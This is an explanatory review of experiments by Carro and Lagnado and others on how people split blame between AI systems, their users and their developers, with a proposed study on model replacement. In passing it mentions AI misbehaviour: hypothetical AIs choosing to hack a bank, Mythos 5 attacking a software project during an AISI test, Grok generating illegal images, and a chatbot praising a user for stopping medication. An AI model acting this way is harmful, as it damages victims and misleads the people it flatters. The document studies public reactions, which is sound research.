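The story in which Brown orders the hack resembles Tay's "repeat after me" game, in which users dictated the offensive words, and the requests for Grok to undress women. The story in which the AI chooses the method is closer to Mythos 5's attack on a software project, although AISI had also disabled safety filters and allowed internet access. People would probably blame Mythos 5 more than Grok, which followed a simple order, but they might blame AISI more than Brown because AISI set up the test.

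### Adding the developer to the story

The fourth experiment, with a final sample of 159 participants, included the developer. In the version where Brown ordered the hack, the developer's tests had shown that the AI could suggest attacks on banks, but the company released it anyway to beat its competitors. In the version where the AI chose to hack, the developer had not run adequate security tests, and Brown had gone grocery shopping and left the AI unsupervised.

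Brown's blame rating fell from 50 in the story without a developer to 36 in the second version, even though leaving the AI unsupervised gave participants another reason to blame him. The AI's rating fell from 74 to 68, which was not statistically significant. When Brown ordered the hack, adding the developer did not significantly change how much participants blamed Brown or the AI. Carro and Lagnado conclude that adding another human affects judgments of humans but not of the AI.

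The evidence for that contrast is fairly weak. Brown's lower rating was only just statistically significant, with a p-value of 0.044 against the usual threshold of 0.05, and his blame did not fall significantly more than the AI's. The experiment also compared separate groups of participants, whose average ages were about 38 and 46. It gives some reason to think that mentioning a careless developer reduces blame on the user, but it doesn't establish that the AI's blame stays the same.

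The ratings are more relevant to X and SpaceX's defence of Grok, which was that users had requested the illegal images. Participants blamed Brown most when he ordered the crime. They still gave the developer 78 out of 100 for blame, because blaming one party more didn't require blaming another less. If people judge Grok's images in the same way, X could convince them that its users were guilty and still be blamed itself.

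Developers may also gain little by saying they didn't know about a danger. Participants thought the developer could foresee the harm better when its tests had revealed the risk (81) than when it had not tested properly (62), but they blamed it about equally in both stories. The comparison is imperfect because Brown's conduct also differed between the stories. OpenAI admitted both kinds of fault over GPT-4o, since it had no launch test for sycophancy and had overruled testers who felt uneasy.

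These results suggest that what journalists leave out can affect whom their readers blame. In the bank story, participants who learned about the developer's poor testing blamed the developer more than anyone else. Coverage of Tay concentrated on the users, and someone who reads only about the trolls has less reason to think about testing.

In a fifth experiment, Carro and Lagnado divided the AI into a language model, which planned the hack, and an "agentic tool", which carried it out. When the AI had chosen to hack, participants rated the tool's blame at 79 and the model's at 70. They rated Brown's at only 28, lower than when the researchers had added a developer. It seems that naming more parts of the AI can also draw blame away from the user.

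xAI made a similar distinction in July 2025, when it blamed code around Grok and said the language model was not the cause. Participants in the experiment distinguished between the parts but still blamed the language model heavily. In their story, however, the model had planned a crime, whereas xAI denied that its model had caused the posts. No developer appeared in this version, so the experiment can't show whether a company benefits from blaming one component.

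Ratings may also exaggerate how readily people blame AI, because the questionnaire asks about it directly. Most mock jurors in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* assigned no fault to the AI system itself.

### The missing experiment on replacement

None of these studies shows how replacing a model affects blame, because their scenarios end too early. Lima and colleagues told participants whether the patient died, and Carro and Lagnado told them what investigators had found at the bank, but neither team told them what the company did with the AI afterwards. Shi and colleagues asked participants who was responsible for replies they had just read.

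In Banks's interviews, many participants said they would stop using the model that gave the illogical writing advice and find another. One said of a misbehaving AI, "I would have actually gone to another model." These answers describe customers switching products, so they don't show whether customers would blame the company less if it had replaced the model.

Ashktorab and colleagues came closest to studying a remedy, because their chatbot corrected its own mistakes, but no company changed anything. Participants were more willing to trust a chatbot to answer correctly after the wrong booking time than after the biased advice or the invented paper.

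A study of replacement would need to ask different questions about the old model and its successor. The successor had no part in the original harm, so it would be more useful to ask whether people expect it to repeat the behaviour than how much blame it deserves. A high blame rating might only mean that people think the company has renamed the old model.

The effect on how much people blame the company is hard to predict from the existing results. People might blame it less because it acted, or because they can blame the retired model instead. They might also blame it more, since replacing a model can look like an admission of fault, and a better-behaved successor suggests that the company could have built something safer from the start.

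Researchers could test this by giving everyone the same story, such as one where a chatbot praises a user for stopping their medication, and randomly varying the ending. The company could leave the model running, restrict it, restore an earlier version or replace it, with the new model keeping the old name for some participants. Participants would rate how much they blamed the old model and the company, and how much they trusted whichever model was now available. The company's apology would have to be the same in every version, or researchers couldn't separate its effect from that of the remedy. They should also vary the stated cause, because replacing a model makes more sense if the company has blamed the model than if it has blamed one line in a prompt.

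Posts from real users can't substitute for such an experiment. Everyone who protested under #keep4o had seen OpenAI remove GPT-4o or threaten to, and there was no similar group of users whose model the company had left alone.
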